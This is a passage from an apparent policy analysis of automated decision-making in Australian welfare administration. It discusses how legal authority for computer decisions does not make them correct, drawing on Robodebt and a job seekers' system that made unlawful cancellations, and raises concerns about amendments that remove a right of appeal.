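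A specific power of this kind establishes that Parliament has allowed a computer to make the decision, but it does not make the decision correct. The job seekers' system had legal authority under section 6A and still produced unlawful cancellations, because its software left out a question that the Act required someone to consider. A program that replaced "reasonable" with a few fixed thresholds could have a similar defect.

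Errors would also be harder to detect than under Robodebt, when payroll records could show that DHS had the wrong income for a fortnight. No comparable document shows how much support a person reasonably needs, so reviewers would have to examine how the program reached its result as well as the result itself. Kate Chaney's bill would generally rule out this kind of automation.

Weisenberger, a strong critic of the amendments, wrote that they also remove a right of appeal. Any such loss would be especially serious for automated evaluative decisions. Without an independent reviewer, like the tribunal members who set averaged debts aside, a person's best chance of correcting a poor judgement by the software would be an agency official who is willing and allowed to change it.
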